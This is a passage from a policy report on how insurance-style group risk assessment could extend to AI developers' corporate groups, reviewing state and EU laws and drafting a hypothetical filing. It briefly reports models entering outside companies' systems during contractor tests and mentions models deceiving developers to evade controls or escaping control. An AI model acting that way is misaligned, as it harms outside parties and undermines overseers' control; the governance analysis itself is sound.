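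Computing contracts also create a more direct dependence, because a supplier's failure can interrupt the model and a long-term commitment can leave the developer paying for capacity it doesn't need. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Four quarters of revenue at its third-quarter level would total $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due. Anthropic was growing fast and held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it was not about to run short of money. Its ability to meet later commitments depends much more on continued growth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging the growth rate by a year could bankrupt a developer.

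Some of the debt is outside Anthropic. In one arrangement, a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom supports the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another for $63 billion in October 2026. Anthropic also has a subsidiary that rents chips from Broadcom. Under an agreement of March 2026, Anthropic can pay that rent with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt, and 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a breach. Insurance regulators would recognise the danger of assessing the subsidiary without the parent that supports it.

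A host also has to keep the model's weights on its machines, at least in protected form. Using several hosts can make the service more reliable, because an outage at one may do little damage. But it can also make the weights less secure, because a theft from any host could release the model.

Resale puts another company between the developer and the people using its model. The reseller bills the customer and may be the first to hear about misuse or a malfunction. If the developer wants to withdraw the model quickly, it needs every reseller to cooperate. A reseller might hesitate if its own customers rely on the model, and so might a developer that, like Anthropic, gets nearly half its revenue through resellers.

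### The Irregular tests

Developers also pay outside contractors to test their models. These tests can reveal dangers before release, but they can also cause harm if a model affects anything outside the test. In 2026, Meta and Google both disclosed that models had entered outside companies' systems during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular.

Meta and Google are competitors and neither owns the other, so an ownership chart would not connect the two disclosures. Each company could assess its own use of Irregular without revealing that both relied on the same tester, and each could treat its own incident as a one-off mistake. Someone who knew about both incidents would want to know whether they had a common cause and which other developers used Irregular. The storm reinsurance in the earlier supervisory college example posed the same problem.

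The affected companies were outsiders and could not have protected themselves by reading a contract between a developer and its tester. Contracted testing also makes it less clear who is responsible. The developer may assume that the contractor has isolated the test from the outside world, while the contractor may rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. If both are wrong, each can blame the other for a missed check. Solvency II's outsourcing rule avoids some of this problem by keeping the insurer responsible for the work it outsources.

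### How far the insurance analogy goes

The analogy with insurance groups works well for finances. Developers also have parents, subsidiaries, debts between group companies and promises of support, so the accounts of a single company can mislead in the same ways. A regulator who looked only at the company selling a chatbot might also miss the sister company that trains it.

It also works for concentrations of risk, although many of them cross the boundaries of a group. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each host and sell Claude. An outage at one need not affect the others, so using all three spreads that risk. But a dangerous flaw in Claude would be present in all three services. In the earlier diversification formula, the correlation between the hosts might be low for outages and close to 1 for faults in the model. An assessment that treated the hosts as independent businesses would greatly understate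 the risk from model faults.

The analogy is much weaker for the harm a model can do to other people. Capital rules mainly protect policyholders, who have a contract with the insurer. Most people harmed by an AI model might never have used it or heard of its developer. Someone could use a model to attack a hospital's computers while the developer stayed profitable. More capital would help the developer pay compensation, but it would not prevent the attack, and compensation can't undo every kind of injury.

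This affects what counts as a material risk. Form F covers events that could seriously damage an insurer or its group. If an AI developer used the same test, it could leave out a danger that was serious for the public but would do the company little financial damage. The larger and richer the group, the more harm it could cause before its own finances noticeably suffered. A developer could even improve its result in a financial assessment by moving a dangerous activity into a company with few assets, since limited liability would protect the rest of the group.

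Weights also differ from capital because they can be copied. If a parent takes 20 of capital out of a subsidiary, the subsidiary has 20 less, and a regulator can protect customers by blocking the transfer. If the parent copies a model's weights, both companies have them. The subsidiary's accounts may look the same even though the risk now exists in two companies.

A regulator could try to stop the first copy of a model from leaving the country, but once one copy is abroad, keeping another at home achieves nothing. A group also can't reliably get rid of the risk by selling the subsidiary, because the buyer, the seller or a thief may still have a copy. DeepSeek has published its models, so even a complete list of its affiliates would leave out most of the places where those models could be running.

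## Which of these companies do current AI laws oblige to assess risk?

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require some AI developers to assess the dangers of their models. The state laws place this duty on the company that trains a model, and the EU law places it on the company that puts the model on the market. None of them places it on the head of a corporate group.

### California

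The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model).

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. Only a "large frontier developer" has duties related to risk assessment. This is a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers.

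A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, uses outside testers and reviews the results before a release or extensive internal use. The act does not prescribe a method, so the duty to assess comes mostly from the developer's own framework. The developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model.

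The assessments concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. Unlike Form F's test, the definition can cover a danger to outsiders even if it would cost the developer nothing.

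The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and the act gives it no express power to demand the full assessment.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "affiliate" and "large frontier developer" the same way California's act does, and imposes much the same duties. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

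New York's Department of Financial Services, which is AIG's group-wide supervisor, will administer the act through a new office. The office will receive the summaries on internal use, and a developer needs its agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. It can also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement lists everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the developer, or did in the past five years. For public companies, the threshold is 50 percent.

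OpenAI, which is still private, would therefore have to name Microsoft. Anthropic would not have to name Amazon or Google, because it is now public and neither owns close to half of it. The act does not say whether an "interest" means votes or value, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have to name its founders' company, which has most of the votes on general matters but presumably little of the value.

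Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its act as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an annual audit start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The summaries on internal use seem to start in 2027, since the act gives no later date for them.

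Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The audit tests compliance with the act, which includes following the framework, but the auditor does not have to repeat the risk assessment.

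Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but this rule does not mention affiliates. It therefore does not expressly bar Google DeepMind's auditor from owning shares in its parent company, Alphabet. A court might treat those shares as an indirect interest in Google DeepMind, but the act leaves this unclear.

### Who counts towards the $500 million?

Suppose a holding company with no revenue of its own owns a developer with revenue of $200 million and a sister company with revenue of $400 million. The developer has trained a frontier model. An investor with revenue of $200 billion owns part of the developer but does not control it.

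All three states define affiliates by control, as insurance law does, so the sister company is an affiliate and the investor is not. The table shows the result, along with two variations without the sister company.

| Companies in the example | Revenue that counts | Large in California? | Large in New York? | Large in Illinois? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, sister company and non-controlling investor | $600 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
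| Developer and non-controlling investor | $200 million | No | No | No |
| Developer and an investor that does control it | $200.2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the sister company, the answer depends on whether the investor has control, and none of the acts defines that word. The law firm Steptoe thinks a developer's affiliates could include major investors (*California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*). That may be right for an investor that can choose the board or dictate the budget. But an investor with 15 percent of the votes and no other rights would be hard to classify. American insurance law would presume that such an investor had control unless it proved otherwise.

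New York's new office could define control in its rules. The department it belongs to already applies a detailed definition to insurers, but the act does not require the office to use that definition.

The acts also refer to gross revenue "collectively" without specifying whether to subtract sales within a group. Suppose the developer earns all of its $200 million from the sister company, which resells the model to outside customers for $400 million. The two companies' revenues add up to $600 million, but the group has received only $400 million from outsiders. The same kind of double counting inflated the insurance group's capital in the first example, but here it could bring a company within the law.

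The threshold makes no difference to Anthropic, whose own revenue is far above it. It matters more for a small developer that belongs to a large group or has one very rich backer.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model and has no revenue threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Companies outside the EU can be providers too.

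The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that figure or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

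An affiliate has no obligations merely because it belongs to the provider's group. But a parent company could itself be the provider if it has a subsidiary develop a model and then sells the model under the parent's name. Some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market, for example if the model runs a process essential to a service for customers.

Providers can show they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice or by proving that another method is adequate. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter send a report on each model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it interprets the act and intends to enforce it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

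| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | A large company that trains a frontier model | Same as California | Same as California | The provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Do affiliates count towards the threshold? | Yes, for revenue | Yes, for revenue | Yes, for revenue | There is no revenue threshold |
| Do affiliates owe an assessment? | Not as affiliates | Not as affiliates | Not as affiliates | Not as affiliates |
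| Who receives the results | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The public, and the financial services department's new office for internal use | The public, and the emergency management agency for internal use | The AI Office |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

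### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

No federal statute overrides these state acts. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts to override them so far. In December 2025, an executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws where they conflict with it. EPIC, a privacy group, denies that the agency has this power.

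The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, says the bill would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

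On 19 November, Trahan outlined a different approach, which would preserve state laws that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text is not yet public. Her version may have better prospects than the original because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

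Even under that approach, someone would have to decide which law is more protective. A June draft required audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Illinois's annual audit would have been less strict, but the state's requirement to disclose owners might still have added some protection.

### If a foreign affiliate trains the model

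Suppose a company in Singapore trains a frontier model and its sister company in California sells it. The Singapore company is the frontier developer, and the Californian company's revenue counts towards the threshold. New York's act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but California's has no such clause. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* takes the view that all three acts apply to developers anywhere if people in those states can use their models.

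It is less clear whether the Californian company has any obligations. It did not train the model, but a frontier developer can also be someone who "initiated" the training, which might include a company that ordered and paid for the work. If the Californian company is not covered, California's attorney general would have to pursue a company in Singapore that may have no staff or assets in the state. New York and Illinois may have an easier route, because their definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert. A regulator there could argue that the two sister companies together are one developer.

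The EU has clearer rules for this case. A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU before it sells the model there. If the Singapore company first supplies the model to a company outside the EU, which then builds it into a product for the European market, the Singapore company is generally still the model's provider. But if it has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company that built the product becomes the provider, as Freshfields explains. Some company always has the duty, but a group could use such an exclusion to choose which of its companies has it.

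### If a cloud partner hosts and resells it

Amazon, Google and Microsoft host and sell Claude but did not train it, so the American acts do not require them to assess its risks. Google may have to assess its own Gemini models, but not Claude. Anthropic must assess Claude's risks and publish its report by the time it supplies the model to these companies for use, because that counts as deployment.

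The American acts require the framework to describe how the developer protects "unreleased" weights from outsiders and its own staff. The acts do not define "unreleased", though it probably covers the weights of a model that customers can use but not download. The EU's duty to protect a model's physical infrastructure more clearly covers a host's data centres.

Theft is a bigger gap, because in all three states unauthorised access to weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If someone stole a model from a host, the developer would probably have nothing to report under that heading until the theft led to such harm. The acts also wouldn't require the host to tell the developer about the theft, so the developer would have to rely on its contract with the host.

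Similarly, giving a contractor a model to evaluate does not count as deployment, so it does not trigger a public report. Meta's and Google's incidents during Irregular's tests would probably not be reportable unless they caused injury or enormous damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also be reportable, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

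### If a subsidiary fine-tunes it

Suppose a parent trains a model with 3×10²⁶ operations and a subsidiary fine-tunes it with another 10²⁵. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. The subsidiary has not used that much, so it probably has no duties of its own. Illinois's definition is looser, and a regulator could argue that the subsidiary's model includes the computing from the original training. If the subsidiary, rather than the parent, releases the fine-tuned model, it is also unclear whether the parent has to report on it.

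The EU treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Here that threshold would be 10²⁶ operations, and the subsidiary used a tenth of that. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the one-third figure is only a rule of thumb, and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even a fairly small amount of training, below the threshold, could weaken a model's safeguards.

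A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for its modification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third test does not apply to the original provider, whose later changes belong to the same model. A subsidiary that works on its parent's instructions looks more like part of the original provider than an outside customer, but the Commission's FAQ does not address this case.

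A group could also split the training. Suppose two sister companies each contribute 6×10²⁵ operations to one model. The model is a frontier model because the total is 1.2×10²⁶, but neither company has used enough computing to be a frontier developer in California. California's act adds up affiliates' revenue but has no similar rule for their computing. In New York and Illinois, a regulator could again argue that the companies acted in concert.

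### If someone buys the developer mid-year

Suppose an independent developer has revenue of $200 million in 2026, and a company with revenue of $10 billion that year buys it on 1 July 2027. The acts count the revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, but don't specify when a company must have been an affiliate for its revenue to count.

If the buyer's 2026 revenue counts as soon as the buyer owns the developer, the developer becomes large on 1 July 2027. If that revenue doesn't count because the two companies were not affiliates in 2026, the developer stays small until January 2028. In California and New York, this second reading would mean six more months without a framework. In Illinois, a newly large developer has at least 90 days before the audit duty starts, so the duty would begin on 1 January 2028 on the first reading and 31 March 2028 on the second.

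New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement if the ownership information changes materially, so their regulators should at least learn about the purchase.

Buying the weights without the company creates a worse problem. The buyer has not trained anything, so it does not clearly fit the definition of a frontier developer. The seller may no longer be able to control what happens to the model it trained. In New York and Illinois, transferring the model also requires a new disclosure statement, but only a large frontier developer has to file one. The buyer also fits the EU's definition poorly, since it neither developed the model nor had it developed.

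### Counting affiliates without assessing them

In the revenue example, the sister company's $400 million qualifies the developer as large. The developer then has to assess its own frontier models, but the assessment might leave out the sister company entirely. Under Solvency II, by contrast, the company at the head of an insurance group has to assess the material risks from every company in the group.

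California's legislature seems to have used affiliates' revenue mainly as a measure of resources. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers", and its findings mention the burden on smaller companies. This is reasonable, because a group can pay for safety work with money from any of its companies. But a sister company can also affect the risk by using the model, storing its weights or giving its developer a reason to hurry.

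The American acts cover risks from a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. If the sister company runs a copy on its own computers and counts as a "third party", the developer has deployed the model and must publish a report. If the sister company isn't a third party, its use may count as the developer's internal use, and the developer would send the state a confidential summary instead. The acts don't define "third party" or "internal use", so a developer could choose the interpretation that keeps more of its assessment private.

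The EU's duty is broader, because a provider must assess systemic risks from its model's use as well as its development. The assessment should cover use by affiliates, but not necessarily pressure from them. For example, if SpaceX cut xAI's testing budget, xAI might mention this in its own assessment, but neither the EU nor the three states would require SpaceX, as the parent, to assess the effect of its decision.

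## How could a group-wide assessment duty for AI developers be written?

Current AI laws require a developer to assess its models, but they don't require anyone to assess the group it belongs to. A legislature that wanted to change this would have to decide which developers the law applies to, which companies the assessment covers, and who has to produce it. Most of the published debate is about the first question.

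### Regulating the developer instead of its models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

Laws that cover AI models usually select them by the amount of computing used to train them, as a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the proxy is getting worse. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when given more computing time, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller version beat many leading models at coding, but it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Training compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data, or a failed run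 that the developer had to restart.

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds still don't count the computing a model uses to answer questions. It cites four ways to build a frontier-level model while staying below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer could let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or quietly abolish an internal body that guards against such risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. One can carry out complex tasks by itself but has no secret information about biological weapons, while the other is much weaker but has that information. Separate assessments would miss what the two could do together. In their example one company has both models, but the same reasoning applies if the models belong to sister companies.

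They draw partly on financial regulation. What a manufacturer does after releasing a medicine doesn't usually make it more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think AI is more like banking, because a widely used model needs continuous monitoring.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The developer's duties could be as light as regular disclosure or as heavy as the inspections at nuclear plants. A requirement between those two would be a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose among these options, and they say they may disagree with each other about the details.

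A developer could try to avoid the threshold by dividing its research among sister companies. If three companies spend $400 million each, the group spends $1.2 billion but no company reaches the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has remedies for this. Courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" and make owners answer for a company's obligations, labour law can treat closely connected companies as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies work at the frontier.

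This argument is mostly persuasive, but the sample wording covers "an individual or entity" and doesn't add up affiliates' spending, so a regulator might have to win the argument in court. Counting affiliates' spending in the definition would be simpler, as three American states already do with revenue. These remedies also depend on close links between companies, so they probably wouldn't reach a cloud provider that only has a contract with the developer.

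Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about missing dangerous developers. If cheap models could help people make biological weapons, a company that spends $50 million might be as dangerous as one that spends $5 billion. They admit that they have no very good answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts the state's governor convened, similarly cautioned that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

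The California experts thought training compute might be the most attractive threshold. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, also preferred it for now, because it tracks capability fairly well and is clear and hard to evade. They would combine it with tests of what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants a definition based on capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a danger in that approach, because developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if the law applied only to models that had them.

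These objections all concern which developers to cover. A law could select developers by training compute and still require an assessment of the whole group. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves think a compute threshold together with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

### Giving supervisors discretion

An assessment is more useful if someone can challenge it. Wills proposes supervision modelled on that of banks in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post on the research blog of GovAI, which studies AI governance.

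Supervisors would have broad access to information and considerable discretion in responding to it. They could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at every level. The law would ban companies from training a model above a compute threshold unless they submitted to supervision. At first, supervisors might mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

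In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills says governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would achieve their goal, the goal matters enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He argues that supervising frontier AI developers meets this test.

Wills also acknowledges several drawbacks. Supervisors may go easy on companies that pay far better than the government. They may act arbitrarily, or gradually take on less serious problems. Developers may not know in advance what will satisfy them, and hackers may target the information they collect. Wills thinks the benefits outweigh these drawbacks if governments design the system and choose the staff carefully. But broad powers may not be enough, since the OTS examined AIG Financial Products and still missed the danger.

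*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent team inside each developer with the authority to halt any of a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. Developers would pay into a common fund, so that none of them paid its own supervisor. The team's authority could come from a contract at first and from legislation later. Each developer would also publish a "governance map" of who can stop each action and who can override them, which it could do immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

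None of these papers proposes a group ORSA for AI developers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) looks more widely at corporate structure, but its subject is access to American models. It describes how Chinese companies on a Pentagon list could obtain AI services through subsidiaries in Singapore, and recommends regulating subsidiaries, resellers and investors together.

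The design of a group-wide assessment duty is therefore inferred from financial regulation. Insurance law doesn't extend to AI developers merely because their corporate structures are similar to those of insurers.

### Where to attach the duty

The smallest change would be to attach the duty to the company that trains the model, as the state laws already do. That company knows most about the model, and a single assessment avoids duplication. But the company may not know how well a host protects the weights, or why its parent wants to cut the testing budget. It can decide not to release a model, but the parent may be able to replace the managers who made that decision.

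The duty could fall on the ultimate controlling person, as in insurance law, where that person files Form F. A parent can demand information from its subsidiaries and make them stop using a model. It can also create risk, for example by insisting on an early launch, so there is good reason to hold it responsible for the group.

But the head of the group can be hard to identify, as at Anthropic, where the trust and the founders' company share control. An AI law could let the regulator choose between several controllers, as insurance supervisors do under the IAIS standard. A parent whose main business isn't AI might also leave the form to its AI subsidiary. In the NAIC's Form F survey, regulators complained that many reports were written from the insurer's point of view rather than the parent's.

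A duty at the top of the group could burden passive investors too. Suppose a pension fund owns 12 percent of a developer's voting shares and has no other influence. American insurance law would presume that the fund has control unless the fund showed otherwise. An AI law could drop the presumption for investors with no board seat, veto or supply contract, or let them file a short disclaimer. Arnold and Bernardo recommend exemptions and lighter duties as alternatives to changing a threshold. They had entities such as small businesses in mind, but the same tools could work for passive investors.

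A much wider duty would cover every company that can run or change the model. On paper, this would close the most gaps, because it would include hosts and companies that fine-tune the model. A host's voluntary safety policy may not cover models from other developers. Amazon's deployment commitment, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers frontier models "developed by Amazon", which, read literally, excludes Anthropic's Claude.

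But Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would then each have to assess Claude, and much of their work would overlap. If a developer published its weights, anyone who downloaded them would have the same duty, and no regulator could enforce it.

Separate assessments could also miss the total risk. Suppose four companies each hold a copy of the weights, and each correctly estimates a 1 percent chance that someone will steal its copy this year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 percent. A single theft could release the model, so the overall risk is nearly four times what any of the companies reports. For outages, the chance that all four services fail together can be much lower than the chance that any one fails. If each service is down 1 percent of the time, and the outages are independent, all four are down together only one hundred-millionth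 of the time. Someone has to combine the assessments and know how to calculate the total for each kind of risk.

The developer could do the group-wide assessment itself if the law required statements from partners that do not control it. A cloud provider would state how many copies of the model it holds, who can access them, whether it has had any security failures and how quickly it could shut the model down. An investor would disclose any payment that depends on sales or a launch date.

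*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a similar duty for outsiders. Developers would register their frontier models confidentially with the government, and commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check the registration. If a model turned out to be dangerous, the government could suspend its registration and quickly halt its use. A regulator could use the same method on a cloud partner that the developer has no power to direct.

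| Who has the duty | Gaps | Duplication | Access to information | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company that trains the model | Pressure from the parent, and risks at hosts | Little | Good on the model, poor on the rest of the group | Can withhold a model, but the parent may overrule it |
| The ultimate controlling person | Risks at partners outside the group | Little | Good within the group, but it may lack expertise | Strong within the group |
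| Every company that can run or change the model | The combined risk, and pressure from parents and investors | Heavy | Each company knows mainly its own part | Each can stop its own copies |
| The developer, with statements from partners | Pressure from the parent, unless it also gives a statement | Some | Broad, if partners answer fully | Weak over the parent and partners |

A duty on the parent and statements from partners would complement each other, because the parent has power inside the group and the statements supply information from outside it. A sensible draft could make the parent responsible, leave the technical work to the company that trains the model, and require partners to provide facts. This follows the European group ORSA, except that Solvency II relies on insurers' contracts to get information from suppliers.

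### Wording the duty

The drafters would also have to define what the group must assess. An AI version of "enterprise risk" could be:

> any activity, relationship or event involving a member of the group, or a partner it depends on, that could contribute materially to a catastrophic risk to the public, whether or not the group believes the risk is under control.

This definition adapts American insurance law and is not an existing proposal. It avoids two weaknesses of Form F by using "could" instead of "likely" and by including risks the group believes it has under control. It also concerns harm to the public rather than to the company's finances, and it includes partners.

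If the duty is worded broadly, groups may respond with long lists of remote dangers, as some Form F filers did with general business risks. The regulator would have to publish examples of what it considers material.

Two further clauses would close gaps in the state laws. One would add up the computing power that affiliates use to train a model, so that sister companies couldn't each stay below the threshold by splitting the training. The other would require anyone who buys the weights of a covered model to take on the seller's duties.

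### An invented filing

Suppose a nonprofit foundation holds 60 percent of the votes in an operating company that trains a frontier model. A cloud partner holds 25 percent and employees hold the rest. The operating company owns a Canadian subsidiary, which fine-tunes the model for its own customers. An outside tester examines the model before release.

The foundation would be the head of the group. If the law borrowed the American insurance test, the cloud partner would also be presumed to have control because of its 25 percent stake. If the partner rebutted this by showing that it has no board seat or veto and that the foundation can always outvote it, the partner would have no duty to assess the group. It would still have to give a statement because it hosts the model.

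The Canadian subsidiary belongs in the filing even if the regulator has no authority in Canada, just as a European group ORSA includes subsidiaries outside the EU. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* also argues that frontier AI rules must cover foreign entities. However, it expects well-designed domestic laws to influence companies abroad without regulating them directly.

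The filing would begin with a map of responsibilities:

| | Who holds the weights? | Who assesses what? | Who signs what? | Who can halt use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Holds none | Its own influence on budgets and launch dates | Its chair signs the whole filing | Can halt all use within the group, through the operating company's board |
| Operating company | Holds the original | The model, and the combined risk from the group and its partners | Its chief risk officer signs the assessment | Can halt training, releases and its own service |
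| Canadian subsidiary | Holds a fine-tuned version | Its changes and its customers' use | A director signs its section | Can halt its own service |
| Cloud partner | Holds copies of both versions | The security of its data centres | An executive signs a factual statement | Can halt use on its own machines |
| Outside tester | Holds none, and uses the operating company's systems | The version it receives | Its lead tester signs the test report | Can halt only its own tests |

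Each part of the filing looks reassuring. The operating company has built safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, and the tester confirms that they work. The Canadian subsidiary used very little computing to adapt the model. The cloud partner has had no break-ins and discloses that it will invest another $2 billion if both versions are on sale by 30 June.

The combined assessment is less reassuring, because the tester examined only the original version, and even a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Nobody knows whether the Canadian version would still refuse to help with an attack, but the cloud partner is about to sell it around the world. Testing it would take until August, so the group would lose the $2 billion. The foundation would have to state in the filing whether the group will wait, and who decided.

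Rosenbacke and colleagues would require that name, along with a date, a number that someone else can check, and either a way to shut the service down that someone has used or tested, or an admission that there isn't one. Suppose that in a drill, the operating company shuts down its service in 10 minutes, the subsidiary in 2 hours and the cloud partner in 36 hours. The filing should give 36 hours rather than the average of about 13, because an attacker needs only one running service.

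Each signatory would vouch for something different. The operating company's risk officer could attest, as in an American ORSA report, that the company uses the process described in the filing. The foundation's chair would take responsibility for the filing as a whole. The cloud partner would vouch only for facts about its own machines and contracts, so it wouldn't become responsible for a model it didn't train.

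### Assessing risk without a common unit

An insurance group can add up its companies' capital requirements because they are all amounts of money, but AI developers have no comparable unit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that developers' own thresholds for dangerous capabilities are often impossible to compare or audit. A developer can therefore claim much the same safety commitments as its competitors and still justify a faster release. The paper proposes translating the thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research into minimum standards that an auditor could measure.

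An AI equivalent of the Group Capital Calculation isn't possible until something like this works. But a group can assess risks without adding them up. European ORSAs already include risks that are hard to quantify, and Form F doesn't require an overall figure.

The group can also count some things that matter, such as copies of the weights, versions that nobody outside the company has tested, and the hours needed to shut each service down. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add how long the developer took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. They warn that neither number shows the model is safe. Without a common unit, a regulator will still struggle to tell whether one group is riskier than another, or whether a group has understated its risk.

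The filing could also become a formality, as many Form F reports did. Specific questions would help, because a group can't reuse last year's text to answer "Which versions has no outsider tested?" as easily as it can for "Describe your material risks." Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest disclosures at regular intervals and whenever a developer makes a major decision that could greatly increase a model's capabilities or the risk of severe harm. Launching the untested Canadian version would require such a disclosure, even if the annual filing was months away.

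Better questions won't help if companies don't answer them properly. The California Report mentions evidence that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which a company records an objection only after making the decision, too late to affect it. A supervisor with the powers Wills proposes could interview the people who objected and ask when they objected, which would probably help more than any improvement to the form.

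### Partners that don't want to answer

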